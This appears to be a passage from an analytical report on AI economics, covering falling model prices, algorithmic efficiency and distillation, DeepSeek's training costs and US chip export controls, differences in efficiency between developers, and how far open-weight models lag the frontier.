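Some of the benchmarks include randomised elements that make it harder to train a model specifically for the test, and Tom's Hardware reports that costs fell faster on the benchmarks without them. This suggests part of the 13-fold figure comes from training models for the tests. The figure also applies only to customers who switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears, and few do.

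### Prices across the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured prices across the market instead of following the cheapest model. It collected 21,024 posted prices and placed models on a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

Statistical agencies often measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. By that method, AI prices fell only 7% a year. Developers seldom changed the price of an existing model in this period. They released a better one at a similar price, and an index that follows individual products misses the improvement. Zhu therefore fitted

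log p = α + βθ + δₜ

where p is the price per token, θ is the model's capability, β is how much more customers pay for extra capability, and δₜ is the effect of the month. If δₜ falls, the same capability has become cheaper. It fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price fall of about 40%, or 1.7-fold. The average posted price actually rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models.

The size of the decline is uncertain because it depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the models but made the decline slower. Across Zhu's main variants, the decline ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 natural-log units a year, or 1.4- to 2.4-fold. In the central estimate, the entire fall occurred in 2025, with none between January and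 July 2026.

To estimate the price per completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it wrote on a fixed set of tests. One version of this index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, and every interval included zero. He concludes that the data establish neither a fall nor a rise, and he withdrew the per-task result that appeared in the first version of his paper. The main problem is that all the token counts come from the summer of 2026. He had to apply them to earlier months, so the index can't show whether a model came to use fewer tokens.

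This doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate. In Emberson and Roodman's data, 87 models were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of them, and he says they can't test the 13-fold result. But following the cheapest model does not by itself explain the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. When Zhu followed the cheapest model using his own prices per token, he found that prices fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for those above the 75th percentile. The rest of the gap could come from lower token use, different periods, or the choice of tasks and scores, but nobody has yet separated these effects.

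### From prices to algorithms

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, tries to work out how much of the fall in prices comes from better algorithms. According to Zhu, they found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The price of an answer is roughly

price = operations needed × cost per operation × markup

and only the first factor measures algorithmic efficiency.

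To limit the effect of the markup, Gundlach and his co-authors looked at open-weight models separately. Any company with suitable chips can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price close to the cost. When OpenAI lowers the price of a closed model, it may just be accepting less profit. They then divided the fall in open-weight model prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year.

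Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that hardware improvement would cut prices about 4.5-fold a year. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the remaining factor of 2.9 would be left for lower markups, training to the test, and differences between the studies.

| Measure | Yearly fall in price |
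|---|---|
| Zhu, same model over time | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, all models, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | about 3-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, before corrections | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman, cheapest model per question | 13-fold |

Earlier estimates varied even more. Epoch AI found that prices per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* cites a study by Erol and colleagues of the expected cost of getting one correct answer, failed attempts included. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

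The threefold estimate depends on how well the two corrections work. Hosts of open-weight models may sell at a loss to win customers, or earn more when chips are scarce. Operations per dollar are also an imperfect measure of hardware for running models, because speed depends on memory and the connections between chips too. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year by an index that includes memory and connections, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A correction based on operations alone would count some of that hardware progress as algorithmic.

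"Algorithmic" is also used broadly here, to cover anything that makes an answer cheaper on the same chips. That includes quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. These gains need not make training cheaper. The estimate happens to match the usual threefold figure for training efficiency, but it is weak support for that figure because it measures something else.

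OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July 2026 show why a closed model's price reveals so little about its efficiency. The company cut Luna's price by 80% and the price of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency gains, some of which GPT-5.6 helped find. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Google had released two cheaper models about a week earlier. Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much of Luna's 80% cut each explains.

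Although the price of a fixed level of performance fell, an earlier abstract of *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running benchmarks on the newest models stayed flat or rose, sometimes to unexpectedly high levels. The full paper associates about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending on running the models. A chart of record scores therefore overstates the improvement in performance per dollar.

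### How large models make small ones cheaper

Some of the efficiency gain in small models may come from compute that developers spent on larger ones. In distillation, a small model (the pupil) can learn from the probabilities that a large model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, and not only from the token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", the text supplies only "Canberra". The teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, so the pupil also learns that Sydney is a far more plausible answer than a random word. Training minimises

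−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the pupil give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can still train the pupil on answers that the teacher has written, including any reasoning steps.

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that learning algorithms have improved as fast as people think, proposes distillation as the main explanation for the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, and the price falls for a level of performance that used to require a larger model. Gains that depend on the compute used to train the large model therefore appear in the price data as efficiency gains in the small one.

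One reader replied that distillation should produce a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it. After that, the gap between Google's small Gemini Flash models and its large Gemini Pro models presumably stays about the same from one generation to the next, so the small models would improve at the same rate as the large ones.

Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case. One developer distils an older version of Anthropic's Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters. Another distils a newer, better version into a model with 40 billion, and the two distilled models score the same. Running costs have fallen about 2.5-fold, even though the distillation method hasn't changed. The reader largely accepted this but attributed the gain mostly to better data, since a better teacher model produces better training material.

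Distillation itself need not be getting better, as the reply says, but the student model's gain still has to be traced to whatever improved the teacher. If the teacher improved because its developer used five times as much compute, the student's lower price is a delayed result of that extra compute. Adding the threefold gain to the growth in training compute then counts some of the compute twice. Restricting the analysis to open-weight models doesn't prevent this, since a developer can distil an open-weight model from a closed one.

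Zhu's data fit Byrnes's account, though they don't test it. The largest monthly falls in his index came when new models entered the market, and most of these were small versions of larger models, such as o3-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. Zhu did not examine how OpenAI trained them. A period in which the compute used for the largest models stopped growing would provide a test. If Byrnes is right, small models would then improve more slowly, after a delay, whereas they would keep getting cheaper at much the same rate if most of the gain comes from better algorithms for small models.

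### Cheap old capabilities and expensive new ones

A company that reaches a new level of performance has little time to charge a high price for it. Suppose it sells the same number of answers every quarter and has to match the market price, which falls by 66% a quarter. If it earns 1 unit of revenue in the first quarter, it earns 0.34 in the second and 0.12 in the third. The total approaches about 1.5 units, so two thirds of the revenue comes in the first three months. This exaggerates the problem, because real sales usually grow as prices fall and customers don't switch at once. But by the time a developer reaches the same level a year late, competitors will already be selling it for a small fraction of the original price.

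Competition can also be quick among the most capable models. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, was about as intelligent as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost about a third as much per task.

Reaching a new level of performance, meanwhile, keeps getting more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, because the compute they use grows faster than chips get cheaper. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rival can offer last year's capabilities on a smaller budget, but the price it can charge for them will have fallen.

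New capabilities may also be expensive to use at first. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent gains depend heavily on compute that users pay for with every answer. Epoch AI replies that this expense may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Both can be true, since older capabilities can become cheap while the newest ones are still expensive.

So far, few business customers have left the leading developers for the cheapest models. Fortune (2026) reports that 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models. Tom's Hardware notes that switching means checking a new model's quality and trusting a new supplier, which can cost more than the cheaper model saves. Customers are instead moving to cheaper models from the same companies, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. OpenAI's effective price fell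 by 38% between 1 August and early September, soon after the July price cuts.

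## DeepSeek and the restrictions on chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models on many tests and had, by DeepSeek's account, cost only $5.6 million to train. V3 became the best-known example of better methods making up for less compute. But the $5.6 million was a small part of what DeepSeek spent, and a published method no longer makes up for having fewer chips once rivals with more chips adopt it.

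### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the time each stage took and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
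| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says this leaves out its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. If final runs took a tenth of its research compute, as one estimate suggests they did at OpenAI in 2024, the full compute bill would have been about $56 million. The table presumably also leaves out the cost of training one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's later training.

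Even so, the run used relatively little compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare it with the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on the faster H100, 11 times as many chip-hours. Llama performed about as well or worse.

### How the savings work

The largest saving probably came from using only part of the model for each token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, the experts. For each token, the model calculates a score for every expert:

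s = σ(u · e)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and e is a list the model has learned for the expert. The token passes through the eight experts with the highest scores and a shared part that every token uses. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on any one token. Pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A model that used all its parameters would have needed 18 times as many, but it would also have performed better, so the true gain is less than 18-fold.

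The experts are on different chips, so if the model uses a few experts much more than the rest, the other chips sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty in the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing experts. After each training step, it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

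Sending tokens between chips took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek had the chips calculate on one batch while sending another, which can nearly halve the total time. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines carried less than a third as much data as those inside a machine. This engineering was especially valuable on the H800, whose main handicap was slower connections.

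A second method compresses the memory that attention requires. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. V3 shrinks the token's list h to a much shorter list c and stores that (with a small extra key for the token's position), then rebuilds the keys and values when it needs them:

c = W₁h,  k = W₂c,  v = W₃c

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of learned numbers. DeepSeek adopted this method mainly to make the model cheaper to run, so it explains little of the low training cost.

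The third saving comes from less precise arithmetic. V3 does most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. This makes training cheaper but doesn't reduce training compute, because the number of operations stays the same. However, 8 bits cover only a narrow range. Software normally scales a whole table so that its largest number fits, and one extreme value can then push the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It also copied running totals to a more precise format after every 128 products, because the H800 lost too much accuracy when adding up long lists. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

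Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, 10.9 times as many as V3 uses. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, this accounts for nearly the whole gap in chip-hours. But V3 may also have had better training text, so its mixture-of-experts design may be worth less than a factor of 11. Sanderson and colleagues put the design's gain at 7 to 11, but they also cite a smaller DeepSeek model that matched Llama 2 with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a gain of about 2.

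### Two readings of early 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* describes the resulting debate over whether DeepSeek's success meant that the chip restrictions had failed. V3 gave some support to the view that the restrictions had failed. Meta could buy all the H100s it wanted, yet DeepSeek, which was limited to weaker chips, had overtaken it with a fraction of the chip-hours.

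Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the opposite view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that V3 lay close to an existing trend. He was not neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, but he explained his reasoning in enough detail for others to check it.

He guessed that progress was fourfold a year, so he expected a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o to cost three to four times less to train by then. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as they did. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, he concluded that DeepSeek was on the trend at best.

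That conclusion is slightly too strong. V3 was 5.4 times cheaper than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $30 million, and nine times cheaper if it cost $50 million. Amodei also wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 after allowing for V3's lower quality. With the same allowance, the more usual threefold rate gives 3.8 to 5.0. V3 was therefore on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. Amodei's main point still holds, because V3 was ahead of the trend by at most a little over twofold.

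V3 cost one-eleventh as much as Llama 3.1, which came out about five months earlier. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall only 1.8-fold in that time. But Llama 3.1 was expensive for its level of performance, as Grok 3 was later. That makes V3 look like a breakthrough by comparison, although it looks like normal progress when compared with Anthropic's model.

Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek was short of compute. According to reports he could not confirm, it had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. He valued them at around $1 billion and guessed that the largest American developers had two to three times as many. That many chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, of which the V3 run would have used 0.6%. Sanderson and colleagues, however, quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the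 company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were.

Amodei argued that developers use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to spend less, because better models are worth so much. If a method halves the cost of reaching some level of capability, a company with $10 million still spends $10 million and gets a better model. He expected American companies to apply whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions of dollars. He thought the most advanced systems would need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting that many, though smugglers might hide a few tens of thousands.

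He attributed R1 to timing. Developers had just begun to train models to reason at length, so a run costing $1 million could bring large gains, and several companies could afford one. He expected that to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions.

### What a tenfold saving is worth

Suppose a restricted developer has one unit of compute and its rival has ten. The restricted developer then finds a method that cuts the compute needed tenfold at every scale.

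| Situation | Restricted developer's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Only the restricted developer uses the method | 10 | 10 | none |
| Both use it | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |

If the rival doesn't adopt the method, the saving cancels the rival's advantage in chips. If it does, the rival is tenfold ahead again, a lead of about 10 months at 15-fold yearly growth. In practice, the rival may already know part of the method. If it has found half of the saving on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3.2, it is 3.2 times ahead while the rest stays secret.

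The gap in chips may also widen. If the restricted developer's compute doubles each year while its rival's grows 4.5-fold, a tenfold gap becomes 51-fold after two years. To stay level, the restricted developer would have to start with a secret tenfold advantage in efficiency and increase that advantage 2.25-fold every year. DeepSeek instead published V3's methods along with its parameters.

Methods whose gains grow with compute give a little extra advantage to the rival with more chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a modern transformer, so the same advantage in chips removes a larger share of that loss once both sides have switched to transformers.

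The purpose of the restrictions therefore matters. If a government wants to preserve a lead, a method that both sides adopt leaves that lead roughly unchanged. If it wants to keep a particular capability out of another country's reach, the same method works against it by making that capability ten times cheaper to obtain.

### Small experiments on a large question

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI could still improve if compute stopped growing. They call an innovation compute-independent if its gains are the same at any scale, and compute-dependent if they vary with scale. Using published results, they classified the transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain) and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods include rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, each with a gain of about 1.7-fold.

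They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, a twelfth of what the full-size version of their code needs. To calculate the gain, they divided the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss by the number the changed model took to reach the same loss.

| Method | Classified as | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
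|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster attention code) | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shared keys and values) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer tokens) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

They conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but can't stop it, because researchers will keep finding compute-independent improvements. They don't consider the limits futile, since the largest gains were compute-dependent, but they want governments to pay attention to algorithms too.

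These experiments only weakly support either half of that conclusion. The larger model is only 2.2 times the size of the smaller, yet the combined gain from the three "independent" methods fell by almost half from the smaller to the larger. If it kept falling at that rate, it would disappear at about 220 million parameters. That can't be right, because V3, which has 671 billion parameters, uses rotary encoding and a close variant of layer normalisation. The short training runs may have distorted the gains.

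The results for the "dependent" methods are inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542. A method that ends with a lower loss must have matched the baseline's loss at some point during the run, so by the paper's definition its gain can't be below 1. But the paper reports 0.96, and multi-query attention has a similar inconsistency, so some of these numbers must be wrong. The experiments also left out the transformer's predecessors and mixture-of-experts models, so they didn't test the innovations with the largest estimated gains.

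There is better evidence for both claims. The 31-fold speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun shows that methods can improve a great deal without more hardware or better data. Gundlach and colleagues' training runs, which cover a wider range of compute, support the view that the transformer's efficiency gain grows with scale. Neither shows how much a given restriction would slow a country down.

V3 can't show it either, since DeepSeek had enough compute to benefit from methods that work best at scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) makes this point about the study he co-wrote. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances and thinks companies with a lot of compute are better placed to find them. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading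 company may now use hundreds of H100s. That supports his argument for researchers who have only a few chips, but a company with tens of thousands, as DeepSeek reportedly had, can run many experiments of that size.

### The V4 models and DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's 2026 models show how far the company has progressed since the restrictions tightened. The operation counts below cover pretraining only and come from the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token.

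| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

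V4-Pro came a year and a half after V3 but took only about three times as much pretraining compute. At the general trend of four- to fivefold growth a year, it would have taken 8 to 11 times as much. DeepSeek has fallen behind that trend, either by choice or for lack of chips.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that lag corresponds to a two- to fourfold gap. If American developers used more than four times V4-Pro's training compute, DeepSeek made up the rest in other ways, possibly through better methods, better data or distillation from American models. Such distillation had been reported by early 2025, but Amodei took no position on it. Independent measurements of open-weight models are a better guide to the lag than DeepSeek's own estimate.

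DeepSeek's efficiency kept improving. After pretraining alone, V4-Flash beat V3.2, a 2025 successor to V3, on most of the company's benchmarks, with about three quarters of V3's pretraining compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the pretrained V4.1-Flash is comparable to the pretrained V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the count above, it took 45% as much compute. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better training data, and says the later training used new data and tasks but no new algorithms. The finished model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

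DeepSeek benefits from public research as well as contributing to it. V4, for example, uses Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun. DeepSeek's own attention design stores one compressed entry for several tokens and often looks up only the most relevant entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token and a tenth as much memory as V3.2. These savings leave more of the company's limited supply of chips free for training.

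DeepSeek has also reduced its need for fast connections between chips. In V4-Pro, sending a token to an expert and back moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token. The expert then performs 6hd operations, where d is the expert's width. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second needs a connection of only about 163 gigabytes a second to finish the transfers while it calculates. Rules that limit connection speed but not calculation speed would have less effect on this kind of model.

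Which chips DeepSeek used for V4 is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that it trained V4 on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek says it tested its software for distributing experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the speedups it gives are for running models, so this doesn't establish which chips it used for training. Most other accounts also concern running V4. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, says that Huawei demonstrated V4 running on its chips from the day of release, and TrendForce reports that three other Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products by then. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, Huawei said that its A3 system was ready for training V4 too, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on it.

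DeepSeek could also have trained V4-Pro on older Nvidia chips. At the speed of the V3 run, pretraining would take 7.9 million H800 hours, or about five weeks on 10,000 chips. American rules allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023. Tom's Hardware notes that DeepSeek has faced several investigations into whether it obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore, but a training run of this size would not have required them.

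If DeepSeek did train V4 on Huawei's chips, that would weaken Amodei's case more than any saving in compute would, because he argued in 2025 that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. He also forecast that the most advanced systems would need millions of chips. That part of his case depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and one training run that fits on 10,000 chips does little to show that number.

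## Efficiency differences between developers

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with one or two American models shows how efficient those models were, but not whether some developers consistently get more out of their compute. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to measure this across hundreds of models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They found that developers' efficiency differed by a factor of up to about 60, and two models from the same company could differ by a factor of 40. At the frontier, however, they attribute most of the improvement to larger training runs.

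### A regression on 809 models

The sample covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open-weight models, and many are fine-tuned versions of another developer's model. The measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Mertens and his co-authors left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. They then fitted

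ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, c is training compute, and the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers shared. The term ν is the developer effect, and ε is the part of the individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

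The fitted β was 0.789, which means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. An effect of size ν is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). For shared progress between the first and last periods, this gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5-fold. The same conversion gives these factors for the ten developers that the regression names:

| Developer | Developer effect ν | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
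|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | about 60 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | about 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

All these factors are relative to a group of small developers, so the 60-fold figure is not a gap between two leading companies. The largest gap between any two developers in the table is about 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

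Models from the same company varied even more. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186, possibly because some developers had trained certain models specifically for mathematics. Comparing one model from each of two companies is therefore a poor way to judge which company has better methods.

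### Compute at the frontier

Across the whole sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer 14%, while 47% is specific to individual models. Compute matters more at the frontier because the best models differ so much in size. To show this, Mertens and his co-authors compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

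| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the entire gain, because Llama 2 70B did better than the formula predicts and GPT-4.5 did worse. In a separate breakdown of each top model's performance, compute's share rose from 77% to 88%, which the paper summarises as 80 to 90%.

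This result depends heavily on the slope, β, which fell to 0.467 when the formula was fitted only to the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all. With that slope, the same increase in compute explains about two thirds of the gain, and shared progress explains most of the rest.

The compute figures are also uncertain. The paper uses a website's estimates for large closed models and puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, which came out later, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls that estimate speculative. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the total.

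Mertens and his co-authors repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and again found that compute dominated. However, they put the top remaining model, DeepSeek's V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times the pretraining count given earlier, apparently because they counted all of V3's parameters instead of only those it uses on each token. With the lower count, compute explains about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and V3, instead of 1.5. Correcting the count would also make DeepSeek look more efficient, so its last place in the table may be an artefact.

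Efficiency mattered more below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and developer-specific effects contributed about as much to that fall as progress shared across developers.

### What a developer effect can identify

The developer effect is the average amount by which a company's models outscore other models from the same period with the same estimated compute. This advantage can come from a secret method, better training text, distillation from a larger model, or training aimed at the test. The term "secret sauce" in the paper's title covers all of these except training aimed at the test, but the regression can't separate that from the others. Even a company that publishes its methods will have a high developer effect until its rivals use them.

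Nvidia's result may partly reflect distillation. Its Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to reach the 15% score. Nvidia made it by shrinking a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The low compute figure apparently covers only the retraining.

The regression is least informative about the companies that compete at the frontier. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not statistically distinguishable from zero. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. OpenAI's models used far more compute than small developers' models, so a small error in β has a large effect on the estimate of ν.

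The paper also assumes that each developer's effect stays the same over two and a half years. If a developer discovers something important halfway through, the formula assigns part of the gain to its later models individually. Finding out whether a developer can keep an advantage requires looking at how quickly others match its models.

### How long a lead lasts

Models rarely lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the *Rosetta Stone* scale, for long. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

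Seven weeks understates how long a company stays ahead, because companies often replace their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 overtook it, and OpenAI was in front for more than six months in total. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The leader also depends on the task. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of the overall leader, GPT-6 Astra, on software engineering, by 167 points to 164.

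Open-weight models were further behind. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the frontier by an average of four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which it would still have matched the frontier.

That comparison favors open-weight models, since it counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Even six months may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

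Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, have trailed American developers by longer. According to Epoch AI, the gap has averaged 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The corresponding lag for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

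AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Judging by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, this could take longer. When Moonshot released it in July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly behind the newest of those models in hacking. The Decoder reported that it was still the best open-weight model on hacking tasks.

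The lag may also change in cycles. SemiAnalysis argues that a leading laboratory jumps ahead whenever a new approach appears, such as reasoning or agents, and that rivals then work out how it did so and close the gap. The measured lag would then depend on the point in the cycle. That may be why new open-weight models prompt claims every four to six months that the gap has nearly closed, a pattern Lambert (2026) describes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*.

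### What a lag is worth in compute

The formula for a lead in time can be turned around to give G = gᵗ. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, a lag of four months corresponds to

G = 15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

A lag of six months gives a factor of 3.9, and seven months gives 4.9.

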